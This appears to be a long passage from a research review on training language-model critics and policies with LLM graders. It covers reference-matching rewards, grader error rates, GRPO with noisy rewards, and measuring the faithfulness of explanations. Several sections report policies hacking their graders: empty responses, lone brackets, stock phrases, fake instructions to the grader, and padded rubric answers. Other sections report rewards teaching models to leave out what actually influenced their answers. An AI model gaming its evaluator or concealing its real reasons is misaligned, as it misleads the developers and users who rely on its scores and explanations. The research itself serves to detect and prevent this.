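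Encouragingly, their 14-billion-parameter critic, trained with GPT-OSS-120B as a grader, did match the references better than GPT-OSS-120B itself. On HelpSteer3, 29.2% of the critic's right verdicts came with reasons that failed the match, compared with 37.9% when GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses. This is presumably because a grader can recognise a reason in a reference that it wouldn't have produced itself.

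Wang, Liu and colleagues used different graders for training and testing, so mistakes that only the training grader makes can't inflate the test scores, but mistakes that both make still can.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the finished critics in two ways, both adapted from competing studies. For the Gemma critic, removing the reward for key points raised the share of right verdicts with poorly matching reasons from 17.1% to 25.8% and lowered the average F1 over atomic reasons from 19.4% to 15.0%. The reward improved results on both measures, but the critiques look much better on the first. By that measure, 83% of the full method's right verdicts had adequate reasons, but the overlap with human reasons was still small by the second. The first measure counts only key arguments and is based on whether F1 is above 0.5, while the second counts every claim in the critique.

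Tests that don't involve a grader are more convincing. Wang, Wang and colleagues had their critics choose the best of eight programs for each problem in HumanEval+, which uses automated tests to check whether a program works. The programs chosen by the verdict-only critic worked 75.0% of the time, slightly below the 77.1% without selection. The critic trained on human reasons reached 86.0%. On mathematics problems, the difference was much smaller, 67.6% compared with 66.0%.

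Lai and colleagues used their critics to train Qwen3-8B and tested it on eight benchmarks. Five have answers that a program can check, and language models score the other three. Averaging the two groups separately gives:

| Critic used to train the policy | Five program-checked benchmarks | Three model-scored benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict only | 53.7 | 64.1 |
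| 8B, verdict and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, verdict only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Rewarding the critic's reasons helped by 1 to 2 points on the program-checked benchmarks and 3 to 4 on the others. But every trained policy still did worse than the original on the program-checked benchmarks, so the better critics only reduced the damage to mathematics, science and coding.

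The same team measured how often each critic gave both the right verdict and matching reasons. This rate predicted the downstream policy's average score much better than verdict accuracy did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.37 respectively on HelpSteer3. The result is a good argument for checking a critic's reasons before using it, but it comes from only a handful of critics, some of which had been deliberately trained to raise their matching score.

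Li and colleagues' downstream results are similar but weaker. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows every instruction in its prompt. A policy trained with the EnGRICH critic succeeded on 87.1% of the 541 prompts, compared with 83.7% for one trained with a verdict-only critic, a difference of 18 prompts. Policies trained with the two earlier rewards scored 83.6% and 84.1%, below the untrained policy's 84.8%.

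Results that depend on language-model judges vary more. Four such judges compared the policies trained with Wang, Wang and colleagues' two critics. All four favoured the policy whose critic was trained on human reasons, but its lead ranged from 5 to 23 points. Gemini 3 Pro preferred it in 57.7% of cases and the other policy in 34.4%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 47.2% and 41.6%. In the MetaJudge study, the policy trained with the better critic gained 7 points on creative writing but only 2 on difficult general prompts, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

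### Matching reasons that aren't the real ones

A closer match to the annotators' reasons doesn't show that a critic reached its verdict through the reasons it gives. In the run that rewarded only reasons, the critique supported one response but the critic chose the other, so the critique can't have determined the verdict. Rewarding correct verdicts makes such visible conflicts rarer. But a critic that always picks the longer response and then writes the annotators' reasons would still earn the full reward whenever the longer response is better.

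Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, showed how a reward can make explanations less faithful. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra questions with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use that solution. When they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by 18.1 points, so the model had been using the original. The share of explanations in which the model admitted this differed by only 1.6 points.

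The team then scored responses with general reward models, which receive only the prompt and the response. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, correct answers scored much lower if the model admitted using them, but still scored highly if it didn't mention them. When the team used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy on the algebra questions rose from 74.7% to 93.3% and admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. Accuracy also rose without the solution, and the advantage from having it shrank slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 points, so these results don't prove that cheating increased. On the pronoun task, however, the influence of the stated occupation clearly grew, from 7.9 to 23.1 points.

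They also trained the model on the reward models' preferences. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present. These are the results for the larger reward model, using the majority of 16 samples:

| Task | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward with added disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with solutions | 27.6% | 39.0% | 34.3–34.6% |
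| Pronouns | 12.7% | 26.0% | 11.1–15.2% |

The increase wasn't universal. With a smaller reward model, the rate on the pronoun task hardly changed.

For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues ran each question with and without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a note to the response that the model had used the cue before scoring it. The range covers two rules for when to add the note. Adding it lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons across both tasks, both reward models and two ways of sampling. But on the algebra questions with the larger reward model, the rate remained higher than before training.

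These reward models scored general quality rather than agreement with a reference, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a matching reward. But a matching grader also can't detect what decided the model's answer, and the reference could make this problem worse, because an expert's explanation of Oslo's winter won't include "my teacher says January", even if that remark decided the answer.

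Admitting the real reason can lower an explanation's score under F1 but not under recall. If an explanation has all three of the expert's points, adding "my teacher says January" leaves its recall at 1.0. Under F1, the admission counts as an unmatched reason, and the score drops to 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86. GRPO would then favour the version without the admission. Switching from recall to F1 therefore stops a policy from flooding its explanations with points, but it also rewards the policy for leaving out what influenced it.

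Adding the disclosure automatically, as Ferreira and colleagues did, might not solve this. Under recall, the added sentence would have no effect on the grade, so the developer would need a separate penalty for undisclosed influences. The developer would also have to know which cue to remove, which is easy when researchers planted it but much harder when nobody knows what the model relied on.

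## How much grader error can training tolerate?

GPT-5 mini, the grader that Wang, Wang and colleagues used in training, agreed with people on 86% of 49 critiques. Assuming at first that the grader's mistakes are random makes it easier to work out how much a policy can learn from such a grader.

### Random errors

Suppose that a share p of the policy's explanations match the reference, and that the grader gives 1 to each explanation it accepts and 0 to the rest. Suppose also that its mistakes have nothing to do with what an explanation says, so it accepts every matching explanation with probability TPR and every non-matching one with probability FPR. The average reward is then:

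TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. This is how much more reward a matching explanation receives, on average, than a non-matching one. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 has a J of 0.85, so it pushes the policy in the same direction as a perfect grader, but less strongly. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about the match, and if J is negative, training favours explanations that don't match. On the joke explanations, GPT-4o's measured TPR of 93.5% and FPR of 14.8% give a J of 0.79.

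In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude from a simplified model of GRPO that training with any J above 0 eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and that noise changes only how long this takes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the simplified model predicts.

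They also estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. That estimate is too optimistic for the last part of a run. According to their own equations, the share of bad outputs after training time t eventually shrinks as 1/t² if the grader never rejects a good output, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting a small remaining share to a hundredth of its size would require training for 10 times as long in the first case and 100 times as long in the second.

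For a team with a fixed budget, this delay would mean a lower final score. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the same coding experiments, at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Many teams add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With that penalty, noise lowers the level at which the policy settles, so longer training may never close the gap.

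### Easy and hard questions

The share of rewards that go to matching explanations depends on p as well as on the grader:

deserved share = TPR × p / (FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p)

For a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, this gives:

| Explanations that match | Rewards that are deserved | Learning signal, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% | 64% |
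| 1% | 15% | 36% |

When half the explanations match the reference, about 95% of the rewards are correct. When only one in twenty matches, about half the rewards are mistakes, even though the grader is just as accurate. To make 95% of rewards correct on those questions, the grader would need a false positive rate of about 0.25%, which is too low to measure with a few hundred test candidates.

The last column uses a result from Rad and colleagues. After GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, σ, the average gap between matching and non-matching outputs is J/σ. On a hard question, a perfect grader gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. Wrong acceptances increase σ without adding information about which explanations match.

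Two graders with a similar J can therefore have very different effects on training. Of the mathematics graders mentioned earlier, AceMath-7B-RM, which mostly erred by rejecting right answers, has a J of 0.59, and the language-model grader, which mostly erred by accepting wrong ones, has a J of 0.50. Their error rates come from different test data. If one answer in 20 is right, 62% of the answers AceMath rewards would be right, compared with only 12% for the other grader. Their learning signals would be 59% and 23% of a perfect grader's. If 19 in 20 answers are right, the two signals are about equally weak, at 26% and 28%. A policy that rarely writes a matching explanation needs a grader with a low false positive rate, even if it wrongly rejects many matching explanations.

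### Rare rewards count for more

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much a single mistake matters. If the grader accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted explanation gets an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use this formula in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for a policy they trained against language-model graders. The 7 appears because their software divides by one less than the group size when estimating the standard deviation. Dividing by the full group size, as in the Oslo example, gives slightly larger advantages.

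A wrong acceptance affects training most when the policy rarely earns a reward, because an accepted explanation gets a larger advantage when fewer explanations are accepted. The advantage is about 1.9 at an acceptance rate of 0.2 and about 0.7 at 0.64. In a group of eight, an accepted explanation gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted and 0.35 if seven are accepted.

On a question where one explanation in twenty matches the reference, about 66% of groups of eight contain no match. A perfect grader would score all eight explanations in such a group 0, so the group would have no effect on training. The grader from the table accepts at least one explanation in a third of these groups. So in about 22% of all groups, every reward goes to an explanation that doesn't match, and these make up 41% of the groups that affect training.

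Lyu and colleagues trained the same policy on hard mathematics questions, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. They estimated that a wrongly accepted output's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard questions as on the easy ones. These outputs came to dominate some runs on the hard questions but none on the easy ones.

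Wrong rejections, by contrast, have more effect on easy questions. If the grader accepts seven explanations and rejects the eighth, the eighth gets −2.47, even though it could be the terse but sound paraphrase of the Oslo reference. Li and colleagues' method does not divide by the standard deviation, so an accepted explanation gets 1 − q, which is 0.8 and 0.36 at the two acceptance rates above. This lowers the ratio between the two only from 2.7 to 2.2, so wrong acceptances still have more effect on hard questions.

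### When nearly every explanation gets the same score

A grader can also fail by grading every explanation too leniently, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of explanations that all get the same grade.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a version of this for a reward with two parts. In their system, the policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model, which they don't train, uses it to write a program. Let e be the chance that the program works with the policy's reasoning and e₀ the chance that it works without any. The reward is half for a working program and half for the grader's score s multiplied by the improvement:

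average reward = ½e + ½s(e − e₀)

If s is the same number c for the whole group, this becomes ½(1 + c)e − ½ce₀. Subtracting the average removes the second term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor ½(1 + c), because both are the same for every explanation. The explanations are then ranked by e alone, exactly as they would be without a grader.

The team then tried this with a real grader. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score the reasoning against a rubric, and 573 of 600 logged scores (95.5%) were a perfect 1.0. They compared it with a scorer that they had trained on sound reasoning and deliberately damaged versions of it:

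| Reward | Average on four coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5% |
| Working program only | 52.3% |
| Working program and prompted grader | 51.5% |
| Working program and trained scorer | 54.9% |

As the proof predicts, the prompted grader did not help. It did slightly worse than no grader, but the difference was only nine of 1,228 problems and may be noise. Another possible cause is that the grader's scores were not quite constant. When all the explanations in a group work equally well, even a rare 0.9 among perfect scores determines which explanation training discourages, just as a tiny bonus can.

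Han and colleagues' grader had no reference explanation, but the same algebra applies to a grader that checks explanations against one. A grader that accepts 99% of matching explanations is useless for training if it also accepts 98% of those that don't match.

### Experiments with injected errors

Several teams have deliberately corrupted an accurate checker's verdicts so that they knew the error rate exactly. All of these experiments used code or mathematics, where a program can supply the true verdict, and none used explanations.

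In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of 16 programs, so that failing programs earned the most. Reversing a share f of groups gives a J of 1 − 2f. They then tested the model on 90 other problems with accurate tests. When trained without reversals, it scored 89.0 out of 100.

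| Groups reversed | J | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The last interval extends past the possible range because the four runs at 50% differed so much. Losses were small up to 30%, but Plesner and colleagues rightly don't claim that 20% or 30% is a safe level in general.

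Their setup made grader errors easier to tolerate in at least two ways. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, which by their settings was about 33 times, so the correct verdicts could outweigh the reversed ones. An error in a reference explanation would instead recur all 33 times. They also left the penalty for answers without a code block uncorrupted. Even with half the groups reversed, the model's best score was 59.9, up from 48.7 before training, probably because it could still learn to produce code blocks.

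Reversing whole groups is also an unusual kind of mistake for a grader that reads one explanation at a time. The best score fell by 3.6 points when the team instead reversed the results of individual programs 10% of the time, and by 4.6 when they reversed individual tests at that rate, compared with only 2.1 when they reversed 30% of whole groups. At a 10% error rate, 90% of groups are entirely correct if errors affect whole groups, but only 19% if they affect programs individually. The results for individual programs and tests come from two runs each, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain. Real graders' errors may fall somewhere between these two patterns. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of that.

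The same survey covers other experiments, including work by Lv, El Mansouri, Zhu and their colleagues and the *TinyV* study of wrongly rejected answers:

| Study | Errors | Result compared with clean or repaired rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% on MATH-500, down from 75.9% |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Training collapsed |
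| El Mansouri and colleagues | Individual verdicts reversed at random | Losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% of references replaced by a model's wrong answers | Loss of 1.5 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | All references replaced in this way | Loss of 9.8 points |
| *TinyV* | A rule-based checker's natural wrong rejections | 51.8, compared with 54.5 after repair |

J explains only some of these results. Llama's rewards had a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed its training. The largest losses that El Mansouri and colleagues found may have occurred partly because they left out the usual limit on how much one update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

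Some of the apparent tolerance may come from the choice of model. In one experiment, completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while true rewards improved it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, so it may have seen the benchmark before. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A model that already knows much of the material depends less on accurate rewards, so these studies may overstate how much noise other models could tolerate.

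### Errors that depend on the wording

The calculations above assume that a grader is equally likely to accept any non-matching explanation, but real graders accept some kinds more often than others. The hypothetical grader from the discussion of small edits accepted 60% of explanations with cause and effect reversed and 5% of other non-matching ones. Suppose it also accepts 90% of matching explanations, that 5% of explanations match, and that 1% of the non-matching ones are reversals. Its J is high, at 0.84, but it accepts reversals at six times its average acceptance rate of about 10%.

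On average, GRPO reinforces any kind of explanation that the grader accepts more often than the rest of its group. If errors are random and J is positive, only matching explanations are reinforced. This grader also accepts reversals often enough to reinforce them, so they become more common. Matching explanations should still dominate in a long enough run, because the grader accepts them even more often. But if it accepted some other kind of non-matching text 95% of the time, that text would dominate instead, and measuring J before training would not reveal the problem.

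In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker whose errors they controlled. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning. Then they made the checker accept any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an uncorrupted checker.

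In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. Both models stopped improving before they reached the level of clean training. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept near misses on one side only. This checker made fewer errors, but training with it gave worse results, especially for the larger model, apparently because the reward now pushed all its answers in one direction. Choosing between the two checkers by error rate would therefore have favored the one that gave worse results.

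Patterned errors aren't always so harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though much later than with clean rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a coding experiment in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

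Results with real graders suggest that random errors tend to harm training less than the errors real graders make. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the best score was 70.4, and the policy later fell to 65.2 while the grader's reward kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of correct results. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two graders differed in more than their error rates.

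In another study covered by the survey, training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a balanced test set, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, close to the level at which reversing whole groups lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by less than a point. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. GPT-5 mini's agreement with people on critiques falls between the two thresholds, and its 95% interval includes both.

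Error rates can also depend on the question and change as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reference-free grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. If its true positive rate had stayed at 90%, J would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. The measured rates come from fixed sets of answers rather than a training run, and a reference might have helped the grader considerably.

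## Which grader errors does training find first?

Some of the grader errors that policies have exploited in training involve outputs with no answer in them at all.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting these responses even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

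The team then tried ten content-free outputs on a range of graders, using five sets of questions. The outputs were a blank space, single punctuation marks and short opening phrases in several languages. The last column gives each grader's highest acceptance rate for any one output on any one set:

| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Content-free outputs accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
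| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Llama 3 graded more than nine in ten ordinary answers correctly but accepted four in five responses that had no content. VerifyBench couldn't have revealed this error because its wrong answers are real attempts at the question. Larger graders weren't reliably better at rejecting empty responses. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models were accurate and accepted few of them, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more.

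When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-domain questions, the same change reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Perhaps the model had been solving the arithmetic problems itself and then approving its own answers, but nobody has confirmed this.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues got very different results from the same model in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of each of six kinds of empty or manipulative output. Their prompt left out the question and told the grader to reject nonsense. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure the rate again.

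Huang and colleagues also saw a policy exploit such errors in training. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training iterations with this grader, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell, and training collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single character or a long run of meaningless text.

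The original model, before fine-tuning, was a less accurate grader, but the policy trained with it didn't learn to exploit it, even though the original model accepted 23.6% of symbol-only outputs and 20.8% of meaningless text. The fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% and 10.6%, respectively. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the original model's errors.

### Exposure

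Lyu and colleagues turned that suggestion into a number that a developer can calculate before training. The exposure of a pattern, meaning one kind of bad output, is:

exposure = N × propensity × FPR

N is the number of outputs per training step, propensity is the share of the policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the grader accepts. Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded outputs with that pattern per step at the start of training. If there are 256 outputs per step, 1% of them show the pattern, and the grader accepts half of those, the exposure is 1.28.

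They studied 14 patterns, including lone symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer is correct and text written to look like instructions to the grader. For nearly every pattern, they chose one fixed example and measured how often each of seven graders accepted it on 471 problems, because the rate for a single example could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. That difference may explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. The fine-tuned grader accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and the original model on only 13%, although their average rates for symbols were similar.

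Propensity was harder to study because the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses contained one. The team therefore "seeded" the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

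Lyu and colleagues made three starting policies this way and rotated the doses so that every pattern had each dose once. A pattern's propensity therefore varied across starting policies, while each grader's FPR for it stayed the same. They then measured the actual propensities from 4,000 outputs per policy on each set of questions, and recorded the exposures before training began.

### Thirty-six runs

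The main experiment had 24 runs with four graders, nine runs with three other graders, and three runs with an unseeded policy. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the grader's verdict was the only reward. The team counted a pattern as exploited once wrongly accepted outputs of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited the grader in 12 runs. This is how often each measure had ranked the first exploited pattern highest:

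| Measure | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had the highest product of false positive rate and propensity, but not the highest value of either. The 12 runs aren't fully independent, because they began from three seeded policies.

FPR alone still predicted quite well which patterns policies would exploit. In the 24 runs with the first four graders, it ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Predicting from ordinary accuracy, by assuming that policies would exploit the less accurate graders, gave 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

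Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, exploitation never began for patterns with an exposure below 1.92. Where it did begin, the pattern had already been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

All 12 cases occurred on hard questions, where an accepted output gets a larger advantage. A pattern also spreads only if the grader accepts it more often than the other outputs in its group, which is harder to do on easy questions. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard questions and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so a pattern accepted half the time is well above average on hard questions and below average on easy ones. Some patterns on easy questions had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread. The hard and easy questions came from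 different sources, which could account for part of the difference.

### When the less accepted pattern wins

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would disagree with FPR or with propensity. One run used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the grader and seeded a lone bracket and a stock opening phrase:

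| | Lone bracket | Opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's outputs | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| Expected number among 256 outputs | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Share that the grader accepts | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure | 4.3 | 1.5 |

The policy wrote the bracket almost four times as often as the opening phrase, so the bracket was rewarded about three times as often. Use of the bracket rose sharply first, at step 40, within the predicted range of 33 to 117. A test of the grader alone would have predicted that the opening phrase would rise first.

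The opening phrase began to spread rapidly at step 50 and had replaced the bracket by the end of the run. At the start, the grader accepted only about a fifth of all outputs, so both patterns did better than average. As brackets filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards the bracket's own rate of 69%. Outputs with a bracket then no longer did better than average, but those with the opening phrase, which the grader accepted 86% of the time, still did. Exposure therefore predicts which error a policy will exploit first, but a pattern with a higher FPR can take over later if the policy still produces it. In another run, the policy had stopped producing the more widely accepted pattern by then, and the pattern it exploited first stayed in place.

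In all six runs, training first found the pattern with the higher exposure. In two of them, this was the rarer pattern, and training found it first because the grader accepted it three times as often as the other.

The team also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. Exposure predicted the new winning pattern in three of them and FPR in none. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the original winner, but the model began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In the run where exposure failed, the grader accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the average output 26% of the time, so using that pattern would have raised the acceptance rate only slightly. A better score would therefore use the amount by which a pattern's FPR exceeds the average acceptance rate. On the first 24 runs, such a score separated exploited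 from unexploited patterns 99.3% of the time.

### Does this happen without seeding?

None of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation. Even if a grader had accepted all 19 patterned responses that the policy wrote naturally, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that came to dominate a run. At an exposure that low, the team's timing formula gives more than 10,000 steps before exploitation, although the formula may not hold so far outside its data.

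Yet the policies in the other two studies found content-free outputs without any seeding. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides a third example. It used a language model to check whether an agent's messages were equivalent to reference messages. During reinforcement learning, the agent found messages that the check wrongly accepted, and the team had to add a check on the messages' style. So policies do find exploits without seeding, and the small policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments may be unusually unlikely to find them. A policy's propensity to exploit the grader can also rise during training for reasons that a sample from the starting policy doesn't show.

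*SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin exploiting its reward at very different times under different training settings. The threshold of 1.92 and the timing formula therefore probably apply only to runs much like those of Lyu and colleagues, who trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems with whole-number answers. They also tracked only 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might find others.

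Newer graders differ sharply in how often they accept these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the lone bracket on 84.7% of problems but none of the other 13 patterns on more than 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, tested with the same prompt, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%. An average over all 14 patterns would make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B look fairly safe, although accepting the lone bracket can ruin a training run if the policy writes it often enough.

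### Rubrics and partial credit

Studies of longer text are more relevant to explanations. Many of them use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is similar to matching an explanation against a list of atomic reasons.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the policy had just started to receive credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

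| Grader and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column is a share of all criteria and uses the majority verdict of the three models, but the difference between the columns is still large. A grader that wrongly credited about one in 20 criteria before training wrongly gave about one in five of the credits that training added. With GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

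Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied or hadn't supported. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weaker grader made about seven times as many errors. The policy in this study mostly produced more of the near misses that its grader had accepted from the start, unlike the policies that switched to brackets.

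Even with a better grader, training can exploit a weakness in the rubric. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three stronger models preferred its responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original policy's responses on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the responses more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding faults, so the policy could raise its score by adding material. A recall score has the same weakness if listing more reasons can raise it.

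### Which biases surface early?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a rubric grader. A response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a special format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

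Every feature earned the same bonus, but the policy took anywhere from 68 to 478 steps to exploit it. The team compared these times with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones:

| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |
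| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessing | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |

Features that often accompanied good responses spread sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good content. Six runs are too few to establish this relationship firmly. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the policy hardly ever produced the feature, which would fit the idea that exposure depends partly on propensity.

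Exploitation also hurt performance on the health benchmark. The policy's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bias, but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Graders that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether a grader is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict them, some with reasoning and some without. The graders scored general responses from 0 to 9 without a reference.

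Every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader eventually exploited it, at all four grader sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger graders only delayed this. Giving the 14-billion-parameter grader a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.88 to 0.90, but the policies still exploited it.

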